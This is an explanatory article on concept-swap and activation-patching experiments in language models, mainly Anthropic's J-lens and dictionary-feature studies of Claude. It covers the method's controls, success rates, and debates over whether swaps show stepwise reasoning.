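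Each hypothesis is a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. For the spider prompt, one equation could determine the animal from its description, and another the number of legs from the animal. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. Setting the animal to "ant" gives six legs.

The researcher then makes the corresponding intervention on the network. The base prompt asks about the animal that spins webs, and the source prompt about the animal that lives in an anthill. The researcher guesses where the network stores the animal, copies the activation at that location from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network also answers "6". Under the full criterion in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the network implements the causal model if matching interventions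 give matching results for every pair of base and source inputs. One successful pair or one successful concept swap falls far short of meeting this criterion.

Patching has the advantage of using values the network really produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that considering only such values may be more natural for neural networks. A concept swap instead builds a synthetic activation by setting the amount of "ant" to what the amount of "spider" had been, a combination the network may never produce by itself.

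Patching a whole activation copies everything it encodes along with the concept. Suppose the source activation in the worked example is (1.3, 1.6, −3). Its "spider" and "ant" coordinates are 0.1 and 2, close to those after the swap. But patching also changes the third entry from 5 to −3, and that entry could encode anything, including the wording of the prompt. At a late layer, the source activation may already contain the answer "6", so patching could succeed without the network deriving anything from "ant".

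Researchers can narrow the patch with distributed interchange interventions, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes for variables spread over several parts of a network. In the worked example, patching only the plane that contains the two concept directions would give (1.3, 1.6, 5), close to the swap's result. Researchers can also choose a source prompt about another property of the ant, such as its colour, so that there is no reason for its activation to contain "6".

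Gurnee and colleagues used a related method to test the J-lens against directions that didn't come from it. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The method cancels much of what is specific to one prompt or answer, but it requires a new set of prompts for every concept.

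### Exchanging dictionary features

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a learned dictionary of 30 million features that approximated the output of the model's MLP blocks. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they traced which features contributed to the answer "Austin" and grouped the Texas features by hand. To find California features, they repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

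The researcher must decide which features belong to a group, and a group that is too broad could include features that promote the answer directly. To avoid choosing groups to fit the results, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groupings before they measured the effects of any intervention.

The experimenter also has to set two strengths, one for suppressing the original concept and one for activating its replacement, whereas in a concept swap with α = 1 the activation itself determines both. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. Some replacements needed stronger injections than others, and these were not US states. Such features may fit less naturally into the computation the prompt triggers, which is a reason to choose replacements from the same category as the original.

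The method guarantees some effects of these interventions. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer had to match their diagram of the computation. They therefore treat the change in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### Layers, positions and strength

A swap has to come after the model has formed the intermediate concept and before it finishes using that concept. If the swap comes too early, later layers may write "spider" into the residual stream again, and if it comes too late, the residual stream already contains "8". Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly in the layers between 38% and 92% of the way through the network, where the J-lens gives meaningful readouts.

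Researchers measured how the effect of a swap varies with depth using the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49, and the intermediate values are 21 and 42. To replace 21 with another number, they added the difference between the average activations for the two numbers at a single layer. This changed the answer at around 71% depth and had no effect much earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. A researcher who tested only the layers around 79% could have concluded that the model never used 21.

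The same edit can have different effects at different depths. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. Removing the direction for "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was asked to name the country or to name a different one. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected the model's answers when it was asked to name the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was asked to name a different one.

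This makes it hard to compare success rates between studies. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the J-lens experiments on Qwen and Gemma models, used layers 9 to 19 in models with about 28 layers and layers 14 to 29 in a model with 42. Both ranges cover roughly the middle third, whereas the range for Claude extends almost to the last layer. A difference in results could therefore be due to the choice of layers or to the model family.

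Experimenters must also choose the token positions at which to make the swap. Because attention carries information forward from earlier positions, an unaltered copy of "spider" at one token could restore the original answer. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this on the two-hop prompts by swapping at every position, but this method can't show where the model uses the concept.

Lindsey and colleagues tested where a swap would affect the last word of a rhyming couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had ended with "rabbit". They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", at one token position at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break before the second line. If they had tested only the last few words, they would have found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme.

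Strength is the easiest setting to adjust, so it is also the easiest to tune until something works. In the worked example, α = 0.5 gives equal amounts of both concepts, 1.1 each. With α = 2, the coordinates become −1.6 for "spider" and 3.8 for "ant", which is nearly twice the original amount of "spider". Doubling the strength raised the success rate in one of the Claude experiments. One argument for doubling is that a J-lens direction only approximates the model's own representation, so a normal swap may leave some of the original concept behind. But doubling also doubles the effect of any error in the direction, and large enough changes will disrupt almost any computation. The fairest test uses one strength for all prompts and also reports the result at α = 1.

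### Choosing targets and scoring answers

Hand-picked replacements can show that a swap is possible, but not how often it works. For their 50 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues drew each replacement at random from the same category as the original. In another test, they tried all 12 ordered pairs of four concepts on each of 16 types of question. Testing every pair shows whether success depends on a few convenient ones. It also includes each swap in reverse, so a general tendency towards one answer can't explain success in both directions.

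A successful swap is also stronger evidence when there are many plausible answers. If a swap merely damaged the computation, the model might still output "6" by chance, because few numbers are plausible as a count of legs, but it would be far less likely to output "Beijing". Sample size limits the precision of the results. With 50 prompts, a success rate of about two-thirds has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

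The strictest common measure is the top-1 flip, which counts a success only if the answer implied by the new concept becomes the model's most likely output. Counting every changed answer would include swaps that only disrupted the model. Gurnee and colleagues used top-1 flips for the two-hop prompts. When they asked Claude to think of an item from a category and swapped in a different one, one measure was whether the new item reached the top five outputs. They drew the new items from outside the model's original top ten, so none could count as a success without moving up.

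A top-1 flip records only whether the new answer overtook the others, and not how far it moved. Two invented results for the spider prompt show the problem:

| | Probability of "8", before and after | Probability of "6", before and after | Top-1 flip | Rise in log-probability of "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.40 | No | 3.7 |
| Uncertain model | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.38 | Yes | 0.1 |

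The swap has a far larger effect on the confident model, but only the swap in the uncertain model counts as a success. Comparing the new answer's rank before and after the swap is a compromise, although a move from second place to first can reflect a tiny change in probability. For the arithmetic prompt, Gurnee and colleagues measured the new answer's score minus the original answer's score. This difference measures the size of the effect, and the answer flips where the difference crosses zero.

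### Controls

A swap may produce the predicted answer for reasons other than the exchange of concepts. Each control repeats the experiment with one change to test one of these reasons.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Makes a change of the same size in a random direction | Any disturbance this large would have the same effect |
| Unrelated word | Edits the direction of a word that plays no part in the question | Any edit along a word's direction would have the same effect |
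| Unrelated prompt | Makes the same swap where the source concept is absent | The edit pushes the model towards the new answer whatever the question |
| Answer swap | Exchanges "8" and "6" instead of "spider" and "ant" | The "spider" direction works only because it overlaps with "8" |
| Holding the rest fixed | Resets the rest of the activation to its value in the unaltered run | The effect passes through some other part of the activation |

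Random directions are the weakest of these controls. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Claude, the next MLP block amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A random change of equal size may therefore do little because the network barely responds to it. For some of their ablation tests, they used a harder control, directions taken from the model's own activations on unrelated text. Random directions are still worth testing, because in the *JLence* experiments on two small Qwen models, removing them did at least as much damage as removing the J-lens directions.

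An unrelated word from the same category is a more closely matched control. In the experiment on naming or avoiding France, Gurnee and colleagues made an equally large change along the direction of another concept from the same category, and it had a much smaller effect than removing the "France" direction. For the spider prompt, a similar control would swap "bee" for "ant", scaled to the same size as the real swap, and the answer should stay at "8".

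*JLence* includes a control with an unrelated prompt. Swapping France for China should change the capital from Paris to Beijing in a question about France, but the answer to a question about Germany should still be Berlin. The swap passed this control in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters but failed it in a Gemma model with 9 billion, where the answer about Germany also became Beijing. This is probably because the directions for European countries overlap. The pseudoinverse separates only the two directions in V, so an activation that encodes Germany can still have a large "France" coordinate.

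Swapping the answer directly lets us compare the layers at which the two swaps take effect. If swapping "spider" worked only because its direction partly encoded "8", both swaps should take effect at the same layers. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, as we would expect if the model derives the answer from that concept.

The swap formula keeps the rest of the activation fixed only at the layer and position where the researcher applies it, so keeping it fixed in later layers takes more than the formula. Those layers compute new values from the altered activation, and these can affect any part of it. For example, a change made outside the J-space might lead a later layer to write the new concept into the J-space.

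To test for such detours, Gurnee and colleagues split each direction they had built from averages into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then swapped one part while clamping the other to its values from the unaltered run. If the swap still changes the answer, its effect doesn't depend on changes to the clamped part, but if the effect disappears, it must have passed through that part.

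## What did concept swaps show in Claude models?

Anthropic's swap results come mainly from two studies. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues swapped groups of dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and examined a small number of prompts in detail. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues swapped J-lens directions in later Claude models and also measured how often the swaps worked (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

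### From Texas to California

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If the model uses an intermediate concept, it is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this prompt, a diagram of which features strengthen which others as the model produces its answer. In one branch, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. In another, features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two branches met at features that promote the word "Austin".

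The graph describes a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for Claude's MLP blocks, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but barely changed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with words that weren't capitals. So Claude seems to represent which state the question concerns separately from what the question asks about it.

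Without changing the question, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt. Claude then answered "Sacramento", which would be an unlikely answer if the intervention had only damaged the model's computation.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that on this prompt Claude reaches "Austin" by a shortcut as well as by the two-step route through Texas. They had also pushed the Texas features below zero, a stronger change than removing them. Such an edit can show that the route through the state is able to determine the answer, but not how much that route contributed to the original "Austin".

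One prompt also doesn't show how common such routes are. The method gave useful insight on only about a quarter of prompts, including the Dallas one. On the others, Claude may have worked differently, or the features may have missed what it did. The Dallas question has since become a standard example, and *ADAG* (2026) traced and steered how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers it.

### Spiders, rhymes and antonyms

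Gurnee and colleagues also began with individual prompts. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" at every token position, using the formula from the previous section, and the model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6". They inserted nothing about legs or the number six, so the model's later layers supplied the step from ant to six.

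Another swap targeted a word that the model would write several words later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the change of rhyme word because it came earlier in the line. A swap does little where the original concept is absent, so "fight" was probably active before the model wrote "coming" and influenced the choice of that word.

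The 2025 study had found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Besides the "rabbit" couplet, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line doesn't rhyme, but it leads naturally to its last word, as expected if the injected word had shaped the whole line. One line with "rabbit" injected ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature carries some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

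However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, their feature dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have chosen its rhyme until it reached the end of the line.

In a third example from Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate concept and the answer are in different languages. A prompt in Chinese asks for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and the model answers 大 ("big"). In the intermediate layers, the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. It also shows the word "Chinese", which could determine the language of the answer in later layers. When Gurnee and colleagues edited only the English directions, swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model still answered in Chinese, with 长 ("long").

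The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" here. The earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports a slightly different description. Lindsey and colleagues gave that model the same antonym question in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. The researchers could also change three parts of the computation separately:

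- They replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", which they had taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the question.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, and the model gave the antonym of "hot", again in the right language.
- They replaced the features that track the language of the text, and the model gave the same antonym in a different language.

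The first of these edits needed the synonym features to be much more active than they naturally were. The researchers injected them at six times their activity on the synonym prompt, and the answer switched at around four times in each language. Still, features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese, which suggests that the model shares them between languages. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output. On that view, the direction that the J-lens labels "big" might encode largeness in general and get an English label because the model most readily expresses it in English. The swap in Sonnet 4.5 would work whether the direction encodes the general concept or the English word.

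Swaps can also redirect a decision. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with a single character. When the outcome was happy, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and the model chose A. When the outcome was sad, it showed words such as "switch" and the model chose B. Swapping the strategies changed the first answer from A to B and the second from B to A, so a general push towards one letter can't explain the result. The prompt mentions both strategies, so neither is hidden as "spider" is, but only the one that fitted the outcome was strong in the readout.

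### How often did the swaps work?

Gurnee and colleagues tested concept swaps on a set of 50 two-hop prompts with randomly drawn replacements. The swaps made the implied answer the top prediction in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5, 70% with Opus 4.5 and 54% with Haiku 4.5.

These are high rates for such a specific prediction, so the spider result was not a lucky exception, at least for questions of this kind. Haiku is the smallest of the three models, and its lower rate might mean smaller models rely less on the concepts the J-lens can find. But with only 50 prompts, a gap of 16 percentage points could also be due to chance.

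The 30% of trials that failed on the two larger models are harder to explain. The model may have used a shortcut on those prompts, or it may have used the intermediate concept in a form that the J-lens direction only partly matched. In the second case, the swap would have left much of the original concept in place.

An experiment with longer names shows that such mismatches do occur. Gurnee and colleagues tested 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with names of several tokens. J-lens swaps worked much less often on the longer names. When they instead built directions by averaging activations, as they did for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, swaps worked about as well on long names as on short ones. The model was evidently using many of the concepts that the J-lens swaps had failed to change. All the intermediates in the set of 50 had single-token names, so length can't explain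 the failures there, but the direction for a single token may still match the model's own representation poorly.

For the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues also ran the control that swaps the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. They conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. The timing alone does not rule out every other explanation, such as a component that the concept and the answer share.

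### One swap, many questions

A model that answers questions about France's capital, language and continent might store the country once, in a form that all these computations can use, or keep a separate version for each. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same concept swap, from France to China, in prompts that asked different questions. The model named Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Separate versions are very unlikely to have produced this result, because a single edit would probably have missed most of them.

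The study's title refers to this kind of sharing. Global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. The swaps can work even if the comparison with the brain is poor. Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, thinks the J-space picks out something significant in models whether or not it resembles a global workspace.

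The prompts in this experiment name France, so it is not an intermediate concept. The experiment tests whether different computations read the same direction, rather than whether the model infers an unstated concept. Its success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those for the two-hop prompts.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four types of question for each category. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. Doubling its strength raised that to 101, or about 53%. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports comparable effects across different tasks in models that process both images and text.

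Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded and swaps between animals rarely did, with 34 successes in 96 trials across the two categories. The France and China example comes from the category where the method worked best. The spider prompt comes from one of the harder categories, although it required the model to infer the animal, whereas the prompts in this test named it.

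In most of the failures, the model still gave the correct answer to the original question. The answer implied by the new concept often appeared further down its list of predictions. These failures seem more likely to have happened because the edit was too weak than because it broke the computation, and the improvement from doubling the strength supports this interpretation.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the failures clustered where the source concept was weak before the intervention. Swaps tended to work better when the original activation aligned more closely with the concept's J-lens direction. This alignment was strongest for countries and weakest for number words.

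Part of this relationship follows from the swap formula, which makes only a small edit when the source concept is weak. The relationship therefore shows that there was little to swap in these trials, but it doesn't show where the model stored the information it used.

The researchers offer two explanations for why swaps fail with number words. The model may compute with small whole numbers outside the J-space, so exchanging J-lens directions doesn't affect that computation. Or it may represent small numbers in a way that doesn't line up with the J-lens directions for the number words, much as the direction for "tch" failed to capture Tchaikovsky. The 192 trials can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict weak alignment and failed swaps.

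### Which part of the representation matters?

The results so far don't show whether J-lens directions play a special role in reasoning. For example, a model's full representation of China contains much more than the direction for the word "China", and changing another part of it might redirect the answer just as well.

Gurnee and colleagues split each of the averaged representations from the previous section into a J-space part, built from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. They swapped each part separately across 90 two-hop prompts and counted how often the answer changed to the one implied by the new concept.

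| What the researchers swapped | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged representation | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part was a small share of the representation but produced most of the effect. It also worked as well as the J-lens directions, although the researchers had started from ordinary averages of activations.

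Most of the effect of the part outside the J-space passed through the J-space. When the researchers blocked that route by clamping the concept's coordinates in the J-space, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, or about five of 90 prompts. The 28% alone would therefore overstate how well the model can reason with the part outside the J-space.

They ran a similar comparison on a simpler task, asking the model to think of something from a category and then name it. In one example, a swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from soccer to rugby. Across categories, swapping J-lens directions brought the new item into the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials. Swapping the J-space part of an averaged representation did so in 59%, even though that part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed.

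This second result is less surprising than the first. J-lens directions come from their average effect on producing a word, and the naming task required the model to produce that same word. The two-hop prompts required a different word, and the way the "China" direction is built doesn't guarantee that exchanging it for "France" will change the answer to a question about a capital city. The 90-prompt result is therefore the better evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning and doesn't merely prepare words for output.

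### Arithmetic in order

Arithmetic allows more exact predictions, because a known change to an intermediate value should change the answer by a known amount. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicted 1995 as the year of publication. One way to get this year is to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and the model was using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the predicted year should then end in 8, and the model predicted 1998.

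A longer calculation can show whether intermediate values appear in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues returned to the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 without writing the intermediate values, 21 and 42.

In the J-lens readout, all three values were absent from roughly the first third of the network and then rose together through the next layers. They separated around 71% of the way through, where 21 ranked first. The value 42 reached first place about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. This is the order the calculation requires, but it isn't clear from the layers where each value first appeared.

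A readout could show the values in the right order even if the model used none of them. The patching experiment in the previous section, which did not use J-lens directions, confirmed that the model uses the values in this order.

Each patch worked at about the depth where the J-lens had shown that number coming to the top: 71% for 21, 79% for 42 and the last few layers for 49. The two methods find their directions differently but give about the same depth for each number. The patch for 21 also stopped working at later layers, as expected if the model had already computed 42 from 21 and no longer used 21.

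The team examined the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5 by applying J-lens swaps at every token position in the upper half of the layers.

| Swap in Sonnet 4.5 | Answer it should produce | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top prediction |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
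| 7 for another number | Depends on the number | The implied answer became much more likely, but 49 stayed first |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Essentially no effect |

The first two swaps both inserted 63 but produced different answers. The model doubled 63 and added 7 when 63 replaced 21, but only added 7 when it replaced 42. If the edit had simply pushed the model towards saying a particular number, the answers should have been the same.

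The swap of "doubled" for "tripled" shows that the model's steps need not match the written formula. The number 2 did not appear as a separate J-lens concept in the researchers' diagram of the calculation. The model seems to have merged "multiply" and "2" into a single doubling operation, which it applied to 21.

The failure of the swaps for 4 and 17 suggests that the model performs the first addition outside the J-space and writes only the result into it. The prompt also supplied the number words in the 192-trial test, and J-lens swaps had little or no effect on those either. Swaps worked well on 21 and 42, which the model had to compute, so J-lens directions evidently match the model's representation of at least some numbers. That makes the first explanation for the number words, computation outside the J-space, somewhat more plausible. But 21 and 42 are larger numbers in a different kind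 of prompt, so the directions for small number words could still be wrong.

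## Does a successful swap prove that the model reasons in steps?

When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from "8" to "6". The simplest explanation is that the model first works out the animal and then derives its number of legs. But a model that took no such intermediate step could also answer "6" after the swap. This could happen in several ways, and each needs its own test.

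### An answer hidden in the concept direction

The "spider" direction might contain some "8". Suppose it includes 0.3 parts "8", the "ant" direction includes 0.3 parts "6", and the activation contains two more parts "spider" than "ant". A swap subtracts two parts "spider" and adds two parts "ant", so it also removes 0.6 parts "8" and adds 0.6 parts "6". If that is enough to change the answer, the swap has edited the answer directly, and the result doesn't show whether the model used "spider".

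The answer-swap control tests whether the concept swap works by carrying a hidden answer. Gurnee and colleagues applied concept swaps and answer swaps at different ranges of layers and measured how much each raised the log-probability of the new answer. If the concept swap carried a hidden answer, both swaps would take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, however, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. There is therefore a range of layers where swapping the concepts redirects the model much more than swapping the answers does.

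The control assumes that the J-lens direction for the answer is about as accurate as the one for the concept. That may not hold when the answer is a small number, as in the spider prompt. In the test with several types of question, J-lens swaps between number words failed in all 48 trials. A swap of "8" for "6" might take effect late only because the lens finds poor directions for small numbers in the middle layers. The arithmetic experiment with Opus 4.5 partly addresses this problem, because its patches used average activations instead of J-lens directions and still took effect in the expected order.

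Replacing France with China is further evidence against the idea that the swapped direction already contains the answer. The same edit produced Beijing, Chinese or Asia, depending on the question. If the "China" direction contained the answer, it would have to contain all three, and the model would still have to select the right one.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Google's Gemma 3 4B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they swapped "Texas" for "California" at the word "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". When they made the swap at the last token of the prompt, where "Texas" was also readable, the model answered "California". This suggests that the "California" direction doesn't contain much "Sacramento", since otherwise the second swap should have produced the capital too. Across 40 pairs of US cities, swaps at the city name gave the new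 state's capital in 92% of cases, and swaps at the last token did so in at most 8%.

A concept direction can also overlap with the directions for words in the prompt. If the "spider" direction includes part of the "webs" direction, swapping it partly changes how the question is represented, which would also disrupt a shortcut from "webs" to "8". Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found this kind of overlap in Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to add or subtract two digits and use the result in a second sum. Replacing the part of the activation that seemed to encode the first result changed the value the model wrote for that result in 30% of pairs. After Merin removed the part that overlapped with a digit copied from the prompt, the rate fell to 2%.

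The same test also succeeded on two-hop questions. Merin used prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" and removed from the country's representation anything it shared with the city's name. Replacing what remained with another country's representation made the model output that country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing either a random part of the activation with the same number of dimensions or the part that encoded the city's name had almost no effect.

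### French plus capital

A more serious rival explanation is that the country direction matters but the model doesn't go from the country to its capital. Nanda illustrates this with the capital of the country that makes champagne. The output vector for "Paris" may be roughly the output vector for "France" plus a direction meaning "is a capital city". The model could then compute in parallel that champagne is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two results to get "Paris" without a step from France to Paris.

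Parallel association also predicts successful swaps. Exchanging "France" for "China" would replace something like Frenchness with something like Chineseness. Adding "is a capital city" would then give "Beijing", and adding "is a language" would give "Chinese". So the swap experiment counts against a hidden answer but can't rule out parallel association.

Nanda doubts that the swaps in Claude worked mainly through a Frenchness shared by the "France" and "Paris" directions. If they did, swapping either direction should be about equally effective at the same layers. But the answer-swap control showed that in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer. Nanda thinks this result also rules out the simpler explanation that the two directions merely happen to be similar.

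The evidence would instead favour parallel association if answer swaps worked at least as well as concept swaps at the layers where concept swaps work. Nanda's team found this on two-hop questions in Qwen 3.6 27B, but he suspects that the questions were too easy and used linearly related pairs, such as France and Paris. Since the control can produce either result, the result in Claude is more informative.

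The order in which concepts become readable is weaker evidence. In Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues found that the state became readable before its capital at the last token for 92% of the US cities. For cities elsewhere in the world, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. They compare this pattern to a memorised shortcut from city to capital, though parallel association might produce a similar one. Yet swapping the country at the city's name made the model give the new country's capital in 98% of the world pairs, slightly more often than the equivalent swap worked for US cities, so a swap can evidently succeed even where the readouts show no sequence of steps.

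Parallel association is also more plausible for some questions than for others. Paris is closely associated with France, but the number 8 isn't especially associated with spiders, since octopuses and scorpions also have eight legs or arms and the number has many other uses. The idea is even harder to apply to arithmetic. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the intermediate value 21 with 63, the answer became 133, which has no obvious association with 63 except through the calculation.

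This is one reason Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the causal evidence from Claude persuasive as a whole. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited, he asked whether a simpler hypothesis could explain each result. He found none for several, including the couplet about the soldier, the arithmetic problem whose intermediate values appeared in separate bands of layers, and the choice between A and B, where the full stop at the end of the prompt encoded "repeat" or "switch". Predicting only the next token would not require encoding a strategy there.

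Nanda is less sure of other results. The researchers examined only some of the layers, so the arithmetic bands may be less distinct than they look. English words may dominate the multilingual readouts partly because their output vectors are longer. He also trusts swaps less when the model then writes a long text, because making one word more or less likely can change everything that follows. Overall, he concludes that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens reads imperfectly.

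### Pathways that are normally idle

An intervention can also produce the right answer through a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network small enough to check by hand.

The network takes a number x and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x), and its output is zero times the first unit, plus two times the second, plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

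Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would produce. The patch succeeds even though the direction leaves out the third unit, the only one the network normally uses. It works because the first unit varies with the input and the second affects the output.

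Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The researchers looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

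| What they patched | In an MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, so the model probably did not encode the order of the names in this block. But patching the learned direction had a large effect. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. Removing the corresponding part of the direction in the residual stream made little difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that residual stream patches are less prone to the problem, which is relevant because concept swaps also edit the residual stream.

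In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the proposed test can rule out good directions. In the small network, the right direction contains only the third unit. It fails the test because removing the part that the output weights ignore gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as the standard patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, because a network with one output responds to only one direction in its hidden units. The small network therefore shows how a dormant pathway can arise, but it's a poor test of methods for detecting one.

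The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. The direction in the MLP block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the prediction by itself. Wu and colleagues add that these effects are real facts about how the network represents information, which is true, but a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts can't explain the model's answers to them.

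A J-lens direction can't contain a completely disconnected part like the first unit in the small network. Let n be a direction that never affects any output. Its average effect is zero, so J_ℓn = 0. A J-lens direction is v = J_ℓᵀu, so v · n = uᵀJ_ℓn = 0, and v is at right angles to n. The researchers also derived these directions from ordinary text, whereas DAS trains a direction to produce the desired answer on the task. But a J-lens direction could still act through a pathway that matters in other contexts and is inactive on this prompt.

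### Comparing a swap with the whole activation

One simple check on a swap is to compare it with copying the whole activation from another prompt. Copying the whole activation requires no learned direction, so it measures what the network itself produces at that location. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show that if we divide an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If the whole has an effect of 4 and one part has an effect of 6, the rest must have an effect of about −2. When a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest of the activation would normally counteract some of that effect, so the part isn't a purer version of the concept.

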